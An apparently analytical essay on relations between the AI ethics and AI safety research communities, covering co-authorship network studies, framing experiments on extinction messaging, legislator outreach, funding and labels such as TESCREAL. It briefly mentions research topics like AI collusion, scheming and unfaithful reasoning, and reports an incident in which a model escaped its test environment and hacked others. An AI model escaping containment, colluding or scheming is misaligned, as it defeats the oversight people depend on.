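| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
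| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The comparison with random labels weakens the claim considerably. If these researchers were divided into two arbitrary groups, the same 46 people would still connect more than half of the chains between the groups. Most of the concentration therefore exists because a few people with very many co-authors are at the centre of the whole network, not because of the division between ethics and safety. The remaining difference of five percentage points is statistically significant but small.

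Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors. After 100 removals, the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero, which they call "extreme fragility". But it also fell to zero in both artificial networks, probably because the 100 people they removed included the 46 whose share they were measuring. A falling share also does not show that contact was lost, because the chains may have run through someone else. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity fell much faster in the real network than in the artificial ones, but their results for the top 5% do not support this. After 200 removals, that share had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 with random labels and 59 with random partners.

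They have better evidence: homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. Those authors must have had disproportionately many collaborators in the other field. But 400 people are nearly 9% of the network, more than a handful.

The abstract also wrongly attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, when the table counts authors. The version that Roytburg and Miller published in conference proceedings in July 2026 repeats this mistake, but drops a sentence from the earlier abstract that warned how much segregation would increase if a few authors or papers disappeared.

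A few people also seem to connect researchers within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers. Fewer than 10% of the 1,815 authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter of authors, ranked by how often they lay on the shortest chains between others. The students chose the papers by hand, and one commenter objected that a single training programme had contributed to about 185 papers. Even so, if safety researchers depend on a few people to connect them to one another, finding that only a few people connect safety and ethics is weak evidence of a quarrel.

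### How researchers treat the other field

Co-authorship records miss some of the contact between the two fields, because people can read and discuss work by others they never collaborate with. For the October 2026 revision of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read 3,555 papers and score each one from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields together.

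The scores for engagement and integration sort papers into four modes. Radical confrontation combines high engagement with low integration, as in a polemic that treats the other field only as an opponent. Critical bridging papers score high on both because they discuss the disagreements and still try to connect the two sets of concerns. Compartmentalised coexistence combines low engagement with high integration, so these papers include both fields' concerns but do not discuss what divides the fields. Papers that score low on both are classed as disengaged.

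| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The other 3,392 papers, or 95.4%, were disengaged. Open confrontation was rare, at 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, while safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 aimed at bridging the two fields. Safety researchers could take this as a sign of their field's goodwill, but ethics researchers could answer that people whose concerns already dominate policy, as Silva argues safety's do, have less to complain about.

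A low engagement score usually means that a paper doesn't discuss the other field, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with it. An ethics paper on how companies train models to follow human preferences, a typical safety topic, still gets the lowest score unless it addresses what safety researchers think. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and many of their authors had little reason to. The safety collection draws on 35 laboratories and institutes, including Google Research and Meta, and some of its papers deal with ordinary engineering problems, such as a model that fits its training data too closely.

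The model's scores are also less reliable than the final agreement figures suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared them with human judgments on 272 papers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the human raters had read the model's reasons. Reading the reasons may have helped them find passages they had missed, but people can also accept a wrong answer because its explanation is fluent, so the first figures are the more independent test.

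Errors of this kind barely affect the finding that most papers are disengaged, because that group is so large. They matter much more for the small groups. If the model misclassified 1% of the papers, that would be 36 papers, more than the total number of confrontational ones.

The study also leaves out social media and the online forums where safety researchers do much of their arguing, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The 2023 disputes took place mainly in open letters and the press. A researcher who attacks the other field online may never mention it in a conference paper, so the figure of 32 papers is a poor measure of public hostility.

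### The problems both fields study

One of the two researchers separately sorted the papers by risk, using a list of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. The researcher read only titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the sorting independently. The sorting identified seven problems that both fields study, often for different reasons. Five of these show the contrast well.

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
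|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | Can the person affected understand the decision and act on it? | What happens inside the model, and can people monitor it? |
| Poor benchmarks | Do the tests measure fair outcomes? | Do the tests measure capability, robustness and misuse? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Secret training data | Where did it come from, and is any of it abusive or under copyright? | What has the model memorised or learned to do? |
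| Data that changes after training | Is the system still fair? | Does the system still work? |

The other two are misunderstandings about what a system should or can do, and malicious use, which ethics researchers have taken up more recently.

Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study people who cannot appeal an automated decision, workers whose manager is an algorithm, and companies that collect data without consent. Safety researchers study AI that improves itself, AI systems that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

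Silva found a sharper contrast in mentions of harm to people or social groups, which appeared in the abstracts of 77.8% of ethics papers and 11.3% of safety papers. Part of this gap comes from the definition, which did not count catastrophic risk or "harmful content" on its own. A paper on stopping a model from helping terrorists could therefore be counted as mentioning no harm to people. The gap in methods does not depend on that definition. Researchers used data from human participants in 9.8% of ethics papers and 1.1% of safety papers, and data from audits in 4.9% and 0.4%.

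Silva writes from the perspective of Black studies and argues that the safety field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names a Black community. Silva acknowledges that the classification assigns most research on social bias to ethics, which creates some of the separation. To avoid relying on those labels, Silva also examined the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race. Only three describe racial harm in the language of safety.

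The same study also shows that safety researchers write about much besides catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers at these conferences, or 1.3%, are mainly about biological weapons, AI that schemes, tests for dangerous capabilities, or how to control AI systems that might resist. Nearly three quarters deal with how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Researchers may publish more of their work on catastrophe elsewhere.

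The two fields' goals conflict on some shared problems. Several papers in Silva's collection report that software that filters out toxic language can wrongly penalise speakers of African American English. Someone who tests such a filter only on how much abuse it removes would call it a success. This is a good example of why we need the joint research that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend on how one field's safeguards affect the people the other field worries about.

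They also found that the language of the two fields has become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. That could mean researchers' interests are converging. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound the same.

### Neglect is not opposition

Even researchers who engage with the other field rarely reject the risks or remedies they discuss. In the 163 papers that were not disengaged, the language model also recorded 1,254 positions that authors took on specific risks and remedies. The authors endorsed the risk or remedy in 70.89% of cases, gave it qualified support in 26.32%, and contested it in only 1.36%, or about 17 cases.

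The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because one of the model's categories was "Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives". If an ethics researcher attacked the way safety researchers talk about catastrophe, the model could record her as endorsing critical examination rather than contesting a risk. About 44% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers dealt with catastrophe and how to frame it, so the model had many chances to make this mistake. Still, it would have to be wrong very often for outright rejection to be common.

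Of the fifteen themes in these papers, only the balance between openness and security, including whether companies should publish model weights, was significantly more common in some modes than in others. Only 32 papers were confrontational, so smaller differences on other themes could easily have gone undetected.

The evidence from research papers fits mutual neglect much better than opposition, and the difference matters for legislation. Suppose a legislator hears from one witness about discrimination in hiring and from another about AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the witnesses have just never read each other's work, the legislator can put both concerns in the same bill. If they are opponents, each will testify against the other's clauses, and the legislator will have to choose between them or find a compromise.

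Neglect between the two camps can still do damage. For instance, bias in a toxicity filter may go unnoticed because the people who build it never talk to those who study discrimination. If collaborators come to think alike, as they did in Swiss climate policy, neglect may also turn into disagreement.

Roytburg and Miller believe the divide already affects policy. They point to the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which in their view largely neglects bias, and to UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which do not address catastrophic risk. Two documents with different purposes are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

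Neither team measured political coordination. Many people who draft amendments or lobby legislators are lawyers and campaigners who never publish at machine-learning conferences. Researchers can also prepare for a hearing together without writing a paper, or support opposite bills after writing a technical paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out private funding, lobbying and geopolitics, which they suspect may be the main causes of the open confrontations.

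## What framing experiments show

When Sasha Luccioni called the 2023 extinction statement misdirection, she made a claim about cause and effect, and researchers have since tested parts of it. Supporters of this distraction claim argue that if people heard less about extinction, more attention, money and lawmaking would go to the harm AI does now. Showing that extinction gets a lot of attention is not enough to prove this, because that attention might otherwise have gone to sport or tax policy.

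### Four versions of the claim

The claim can be true of some audiences but not others. The public might worry less about discrimination after reading about rogue AI. Legislators might devote their hearings to catastrophe and let a bill on hiring software lapse. Foundations might move grants from AI ethics to AI safety, and journalists might write about extinction instead of surveillance.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues more broadly that shared visions of AI risk shape institutions' agendas, funding priorities and regulation.

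*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps and questions each one. For example, critics argue that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may in turn have caused the fear. Even if the fear attracted money, richer companies would not necessarily neglect present harms, and the paper cites corporate communications that express strong concern about harms that could damage a brand. A critic could fairly answer that such communications show only what a company wants people to hear.

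People also mean different things by "less attention". Suppose eight of a committee's ten AI hearings last year were on present harms, and ten of its twenty are this year. The share on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but there are two more hearings on them. A critic who looks at the share will see distraction, while a safety advocate who counts the hearings will see a benefit for everyone.

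### What headlines about extinction do to readers

The best test of whether talk of existential risk distracts the public is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening paragraphs on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

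Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with reading nothing. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no estimate.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
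| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Because testing many hypotheses produces some positive results by chance, Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 they had registered. Only three of the estimates in the table remained statistically significant: the two for existential harm and the February figure of +0.18. The February result is the opposite of what distraction would predict, since people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

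Only one result favours the critics, a drop of 0.42 points in May that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). It did not recur in June. The published June estimate and its P value imply that the true effect in that experiment probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. But half the May participants were British, and each rated one statement about each kind of risk instead of all the statements. Either difference, or chance, might explain the drop. The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

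The experiments test the distraction claim only for the public, and only over a few minutes. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. The existential headlines also did not replace other coverage, because the comparison group saw no headlines. In a newspaper, a story about extinction might replace one about bias. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

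A survey of just 82 people had a similar result. Those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias. The correlation was 0.28, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. People who answered questions about safety first were no less concerned about bias afterwards, and they supported policies against it somewhat more strongly.

### Whether extinction messages move people to act

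Stories about extinction can hardly distract the public if people ignore them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such stories have failed to mobilise people. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the agency Blue State, and the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so their criticism comes from inside the safety community.

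Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a poor measure of worry, however, and they also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

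An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

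This ranking does not favour either community. Jobs are a concern of the ethics community, but so is inequality, which scored poorly. Weapons of mass destruction, a safety theme, did moderately well. Bias and surveillance were not among the themes, though Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that stories of bias also seem abstract to most people. Three messages are too few to judge a theme by. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health average, and a single message may have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

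The test measured what people found compelling, and compelling messages don't always lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected job losses to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes a similar gap in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

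A British experiment came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, environmental harm scored 100 on the index of willingness, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure is not broken down by the harm they read about. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had acknowledged that messages that work in a controlled setting may not work outside it.

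The essay also compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest and over 1,800 signed the petition. Marching takes much more effort than signing, so the comparison is weak evidence. The trend in public worry is unclear. The essay cites Seismic research in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe it as steady.

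Some evidence points the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more beforehand.

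### What makes a distant danger believable

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed public opinion even though its subject, nuclear war, could also end civilisation. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, extinction messages about AI may fail because no comparable event has happened yet, and people might become more receptive after a real incident.

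Tests in summer 2026 give this idea some support. The consultancy Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The August script described an incident involving Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Listeners no longer dismissed catastrophe as far-fetched. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and does not give the number of participants, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Still, the tests are a reason not to assume that results from 2024 and 2025 hold today.

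A story about one person may also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI harms such as biased face recognition and chemical weapons. Each story had a version about a single victim and a version with statistics. Both raised concern, but the single-victim versions raised it slightly more. The most compelling one was about an imaginary victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. Safety advocates can therefore tell vivid stories, though they usually have to invent the victim, while ethics advocates can name a real one.

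Engagious recommends starting with jobs, privacy and harm to children, then using the credibility this earns to raise catastrophic risk. An ethics researcher might resent the use of present suffering to promote someone else's cause. But safety campaigners who follow this advice will spend much of their time talking about present harms, which is the opposite of what the claim that catastrophic risk distracts from those harms predicts.

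### Wording and support for regulation

No published experiment appears to have described the same law to some people as "AI safety" and to others as "AI ethics". The closest is a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

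People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The effect was similar for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Left–right ideology made no difference. In China the preference for safety was too weak to be statistically significant, and people with high incomes, high levels of education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others.

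The ethics community studies two of those three settings, work and policing. "Safety" evidently appeals to people there as much as in warfare, so the word probably doesn't make the public think only of rogue machines. But Lundgren and Tallberg compared safety with innovation, not with fairness, so their results don't show which of the communities' priorities people would put first.

Support for particular rules may not depend on fear of catastrophe. In its first round of tests, Engagious found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. It recommends interventions including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a way to switch AI off in a crisis, and more local say over data centres. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general.

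### Emails to state legislators

Legislators write the laws, so evidence about them matters more for policy than evidence about the public. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, an experiment they report in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Each legislator's office received one of six messages at random. A message contained a story, expert information, or background about the think tank, and it presented AI either as an economic and technological competition or as an ethical and social issue. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition.

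Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by recording who clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended it. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the background message. They treat the two as equally effective. Ethical messages also worked as well as economic ones, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Legislators responded more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

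These results suggest that emails about the ethics community's concerns are at no disadvantage in getting legislators' attention. They do not test the distraction claim, because no email was about extinction and no legislator had to choose between two kinds of harm. Clicking on a link also does not show how a legislator would vote, and the emails were sent before ChatGPT was released.

Legislators may respond to extinction arguments differently from the public. The essay on extinction messages credits three people at the campaign group ControlAI with using such arguments to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have supported the measures after a different pitch, or whether the campaign led them to spend less time on other AI issues.

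### Trends in attention and money

Critics fear that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms. Records of searches, laws and grants bear on this more directly than experiments do, though they cannot isolate a cause. The Biden administration's executive order on AI of October 2023 counts against the critics' claim, because it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the claim better, since three of its four round tables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers argued that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

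Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023 also show little sign that concern about existential risk drew attention away from AI ethics. After adjusting for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, and with a rise of similar size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. Searches on most ethics topics had no clear relationship with searches about existential risk. Many other events in those months, including the release of new AI products, could have influenced these figures.

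Some ethics organisations received more money after the extinction statement. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. These increases make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but foundations plan grants months ahead, and the grants might have been larger if nobody had been talking about extinction.

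### How to test competition for money and time

Even a perfect replication of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would provide little evidence about grants or hearings. Survey respondents can worry more about every risk at once, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on two fields. Respondents also do not sit on committees, and a few minutes of reading cannot reproduce the effects of years of lobbying.

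Researchers could improve the survey by asking participants, after they read their randomly assigned headlines, to divide $100 among work on AI bias, work on AI catastrophe, and something unrelated, such as cancer research. Any extra money for catastrophe would show distraction if it came out of the share for bias, but the ethics community would lose nothing if it came out of cancer research.

Adam Zelizer's work, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, is a good model for studying legislators. Working for a caucus in a southern US legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, choosing four of 16 bills at random for each person. Researchers could brief a random half of a legislature on a bill about catastrophic risk, then compare how the two halves treat a separate bill about discriminatory hiring software. Legislators talk to each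 other, which would make the comparison less clear. Randomising whole committees would help, but there are so few of them that the study could detect only a large effect.

Researchers can more easily observe how committees spend their time than randomise it. Dye, who studies academics' testimony to the US Congress, notes that Congress gathers expert information mainly through hearings and that experts see an invitation to testify as a real chance of influence. Researchers could record what witnesses on AI discuss over several years, and compare committees that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not. They would have to allow for other influences, since CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take their priorities from both local constituents and national politicians.

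A foundation could run its own experiment by asking reviewers to divide a fixed budget among a set of applications. Every set would contain the same ethics proposals. Half the reviewers would also get safety proposals, and the other half would get equally strong proposals on an unrelated subject. The second group is needed because any added proposals would take some money from ethics. If safety distracts from ethics, the ethics proposals would lose more money to safety than to the unrelated subject.

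To test whether news about catastrophic risk distracts journalists from bias and surveillance, researchers could count the stories on those two subjects in the weeks after such news broke unexpectedly, and compare the same outlets' coverage in similar periods without it. If the stories disappeared for two days and then returned, the news would have distracted journalists too briefly to matter much.

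## Ideological labels, funding and party politics

Legislators and reporters often learn about the two communities through their critics' labels. Critics of the AI safety community call its members TESCREALists, doomers or effective altruists, while critics of the AI ethics community accuse its members of denying what AI can do or of wanting "woke AI". Each label implies a claim that can be checked, but also serves as a warning to potential allies to stay away.

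### The TESCREAL argument

The philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" while writing a paper with Timnit Gebru. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people new abilities and much longer lives. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variations on that hope, in which people or their machine descendants spread through space, or a superhuman intelligence transforms the world. The Rationalists are a community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong who try to reason better.

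Torres, who once belonged to this movement, explained the idea to a wider audience in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres accepts that technology companies want profits, but thinks the race to build AGI is also driven by a vision of abundance, immortality and trillions of "posthuman" people living in space. In this vision, AGI is the quickest way to reach utopia and, if it goes wrong, the most likely way to lose it.

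Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises how Gebru and Torres researched their 2024 paper. They read the writings of leading figures, investigative reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, tried to control who had children. A second wave appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to "improve" people within a single generation.

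Gebru and Torres place the seven ideologies in the second wave of eugenics for four reasons. All seven have close ties to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and they share many members. The ideologies promise paradise and threaten apocalypse, as some religions do. Prominent members have made discriminatory remarks and treat IQ as very important. Billionaires who hold these views have funded much of the work on AGI.

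Some links between transhumanism and eugenics are well documented. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Nick Bostrom's list of risks to humanity's future included the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children.

The paper also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for one purpose, but they can't properly test one meant to do everything, because nobody can list all its uses. Gebru and Torres therefore consider AGI inherently unsafe and want researchers to build systems with a limited, well-defined job. They add that companies pursuing AGI can call themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products and gathering power. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes this as using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

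The argument makes an alliance with the safety community very hard. Torres regards the "doomers", who fear AGI, and the "accelerationists", who want it sooner, as two wings of one movement whose visions of the future are "more or less identical". On this view, a safety advocate who asks for binding limits on AI companies belongs to the same camp as the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers faster AI development a moral obligation. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while and seemed to enjoy the label.

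Silva uses the same history to explain a gap in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. The frameworks set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, but most have none for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Anyone can confirm the gap by reading the documents, but its connection to eugenics is an inference. The companies might also have left discrimination out because existing law covers it, or because they wrote the frameworks for sudden disasters.

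### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that the TESCREAL label relies on guilt by association. Torres defined a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven ideologies. An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong meets that definition, whatever she thinks about eugenics or outer space. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count. This exception makes the definition fairer but harder to apply, because it requires a judgment about each person.

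In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres partly answer this in their paper by acknowledging that not everyone who works on AGI shares these worldviews, though they maintain that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. Their claim is therefore about founders and funders, and has little bearing on a particular researcher or the bill she supports.

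Critics also object to judging ideas by their origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies this method to Gebru and Torres themselves, tracing their attack on utopian thinking to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Few ideas would survive if bad origins were enough to discredit them. Gebru and Torres can reply that they also cite what prominent people say today. Those statements are the stronger evidence, though they do not show what thousands of followers believe.

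Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who took only that risk seriously would have reason to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists do not campaign for one, because they think AI is more dangerous. A longtermist who thought AI harmless might well put the climate first. The earlier arithmetic about the medical software also supports Brennan's view.

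Other objections come from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh call the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory. They argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the label hides, and that the left needs its own hopeful account of technology. They were still making this case in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

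The number of safety researchers who reject longtermism is uncertain. The best evidence concerns effective altruists, a group that overlaps with safety researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found "lukewarm views about longtermism" among people active in effective altruism, who generally rated AI risk and other existential risks as less promising causes than some alternatives. One critic noted that people may call a cause "promising" because it is still small. Others argued that the most committed members do favour longtermist causes. Berg replied that the survey had covered only people who spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The dispute at least shows that people cannot infer someone's view of the far future from their involvement in effective altruism.

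Brennan does find the label useful for outsiders because it identifies beliefs that political opponents share. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly every policy, but both expect the future to become very strange very soon, and both want humanity's descendants to spread across the stars.

Under the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF), however, members of a coalition must agree about the policy issue and work together, so a shared picture of the future is not enough. Yudkowsky and Andreessen neither agree about AI policy nor work together. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely. According to Brennan, so does Torres, who supports a moratorium that might be permanent. The label therefore groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen, an investor who would fight such a moratorium, and separates him from Torres, a critic who wants one.

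### Doomers, effective altruists and deniers

In the 2000s, before the AI dispute, people in online forums about oil shortages used "doomer" for those who expected industrial civilisation to collapse. In AI debates, the word covers both Yudkowsky and people who only think the risk deserves precautions. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, and few would call someone a doomer for buying insurance against a 5% chance of fire. The word also suggests a gloomy temperament, so a legislator who hears it may not ask whether the proposed safety test would work.

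The label "effective altruist" works differently because it suggests a hidden sponsor. It became more damaging after Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, turned out to have run an enormous fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. The blogger bradleclerc writes in *Closing the Gap* that OpenSecrets, which researches campaign finance, called the group's political committees "tied to Anthropic insiders and the effective altruism movement".

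Voters have good reason to want to know who funds a campaign over a bill. Describing the funders becomes guilt by association only when someone does it instead of discussing the bill. One check is whether the critic would drop the objection if a trade union had paid for the same campaign.

Safety researchers, in turn, accuse ethics researchers of denying what AI can do. They base this largely on the Stochastic Parrots paper and the reply to the pause letter. The accusation mixes up the beliefs that language models do not understand what they write, that they cannot do difficult intellectual work, and that companies exaggerate what the models can do.

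The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped produce refutes the second belief, at least for mathematics. It leaves the first belief open, because people who call the model a parrot are talking about meaning, and a proof checker doesn't test for meaning. Judging the third belief requires examining each announcement separately, as Kapoor and his colleagues did with Google's operating system. Gebru and Torres's objection to machines with no defined purpose gets stronger as the machines become more capable, so an ethics advocate could accept every recent result and still oppose AGI.

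Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, which they call the scoping argument, that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems and so produce recommendations that engineers cannot build into a model. This is sometimes true, but the ethics community addresses many of its demands to legislators. For example, a law that lets people appeal against an automated decision can work without any change to the software.

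### Accurate suspicion or devil shift

Much of this name-calling looks like the devil shift, in which people overrate both the power and the malice of their opponents. Torres writes that the TESCREAL ideologies have "infiltrated the highest echelons of power" and calls them a behemoth. After critics attacked Bostrom over an old racist email, he complained of "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes". Torres says he meant social justice activists, and the phrase attributes malice to them but little power.

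Grouping different people under one label also makes an opponent look stronger. A movement that includes Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Andreessen as well as Yudkowsky is immensely powerful. Without those three, Yudkowsky's side consists of some non-profits, a few rich donors and researchers whom the companies often ignore. Whether Torres exaggerates the movement's power therefore depends on who counts as part of it.

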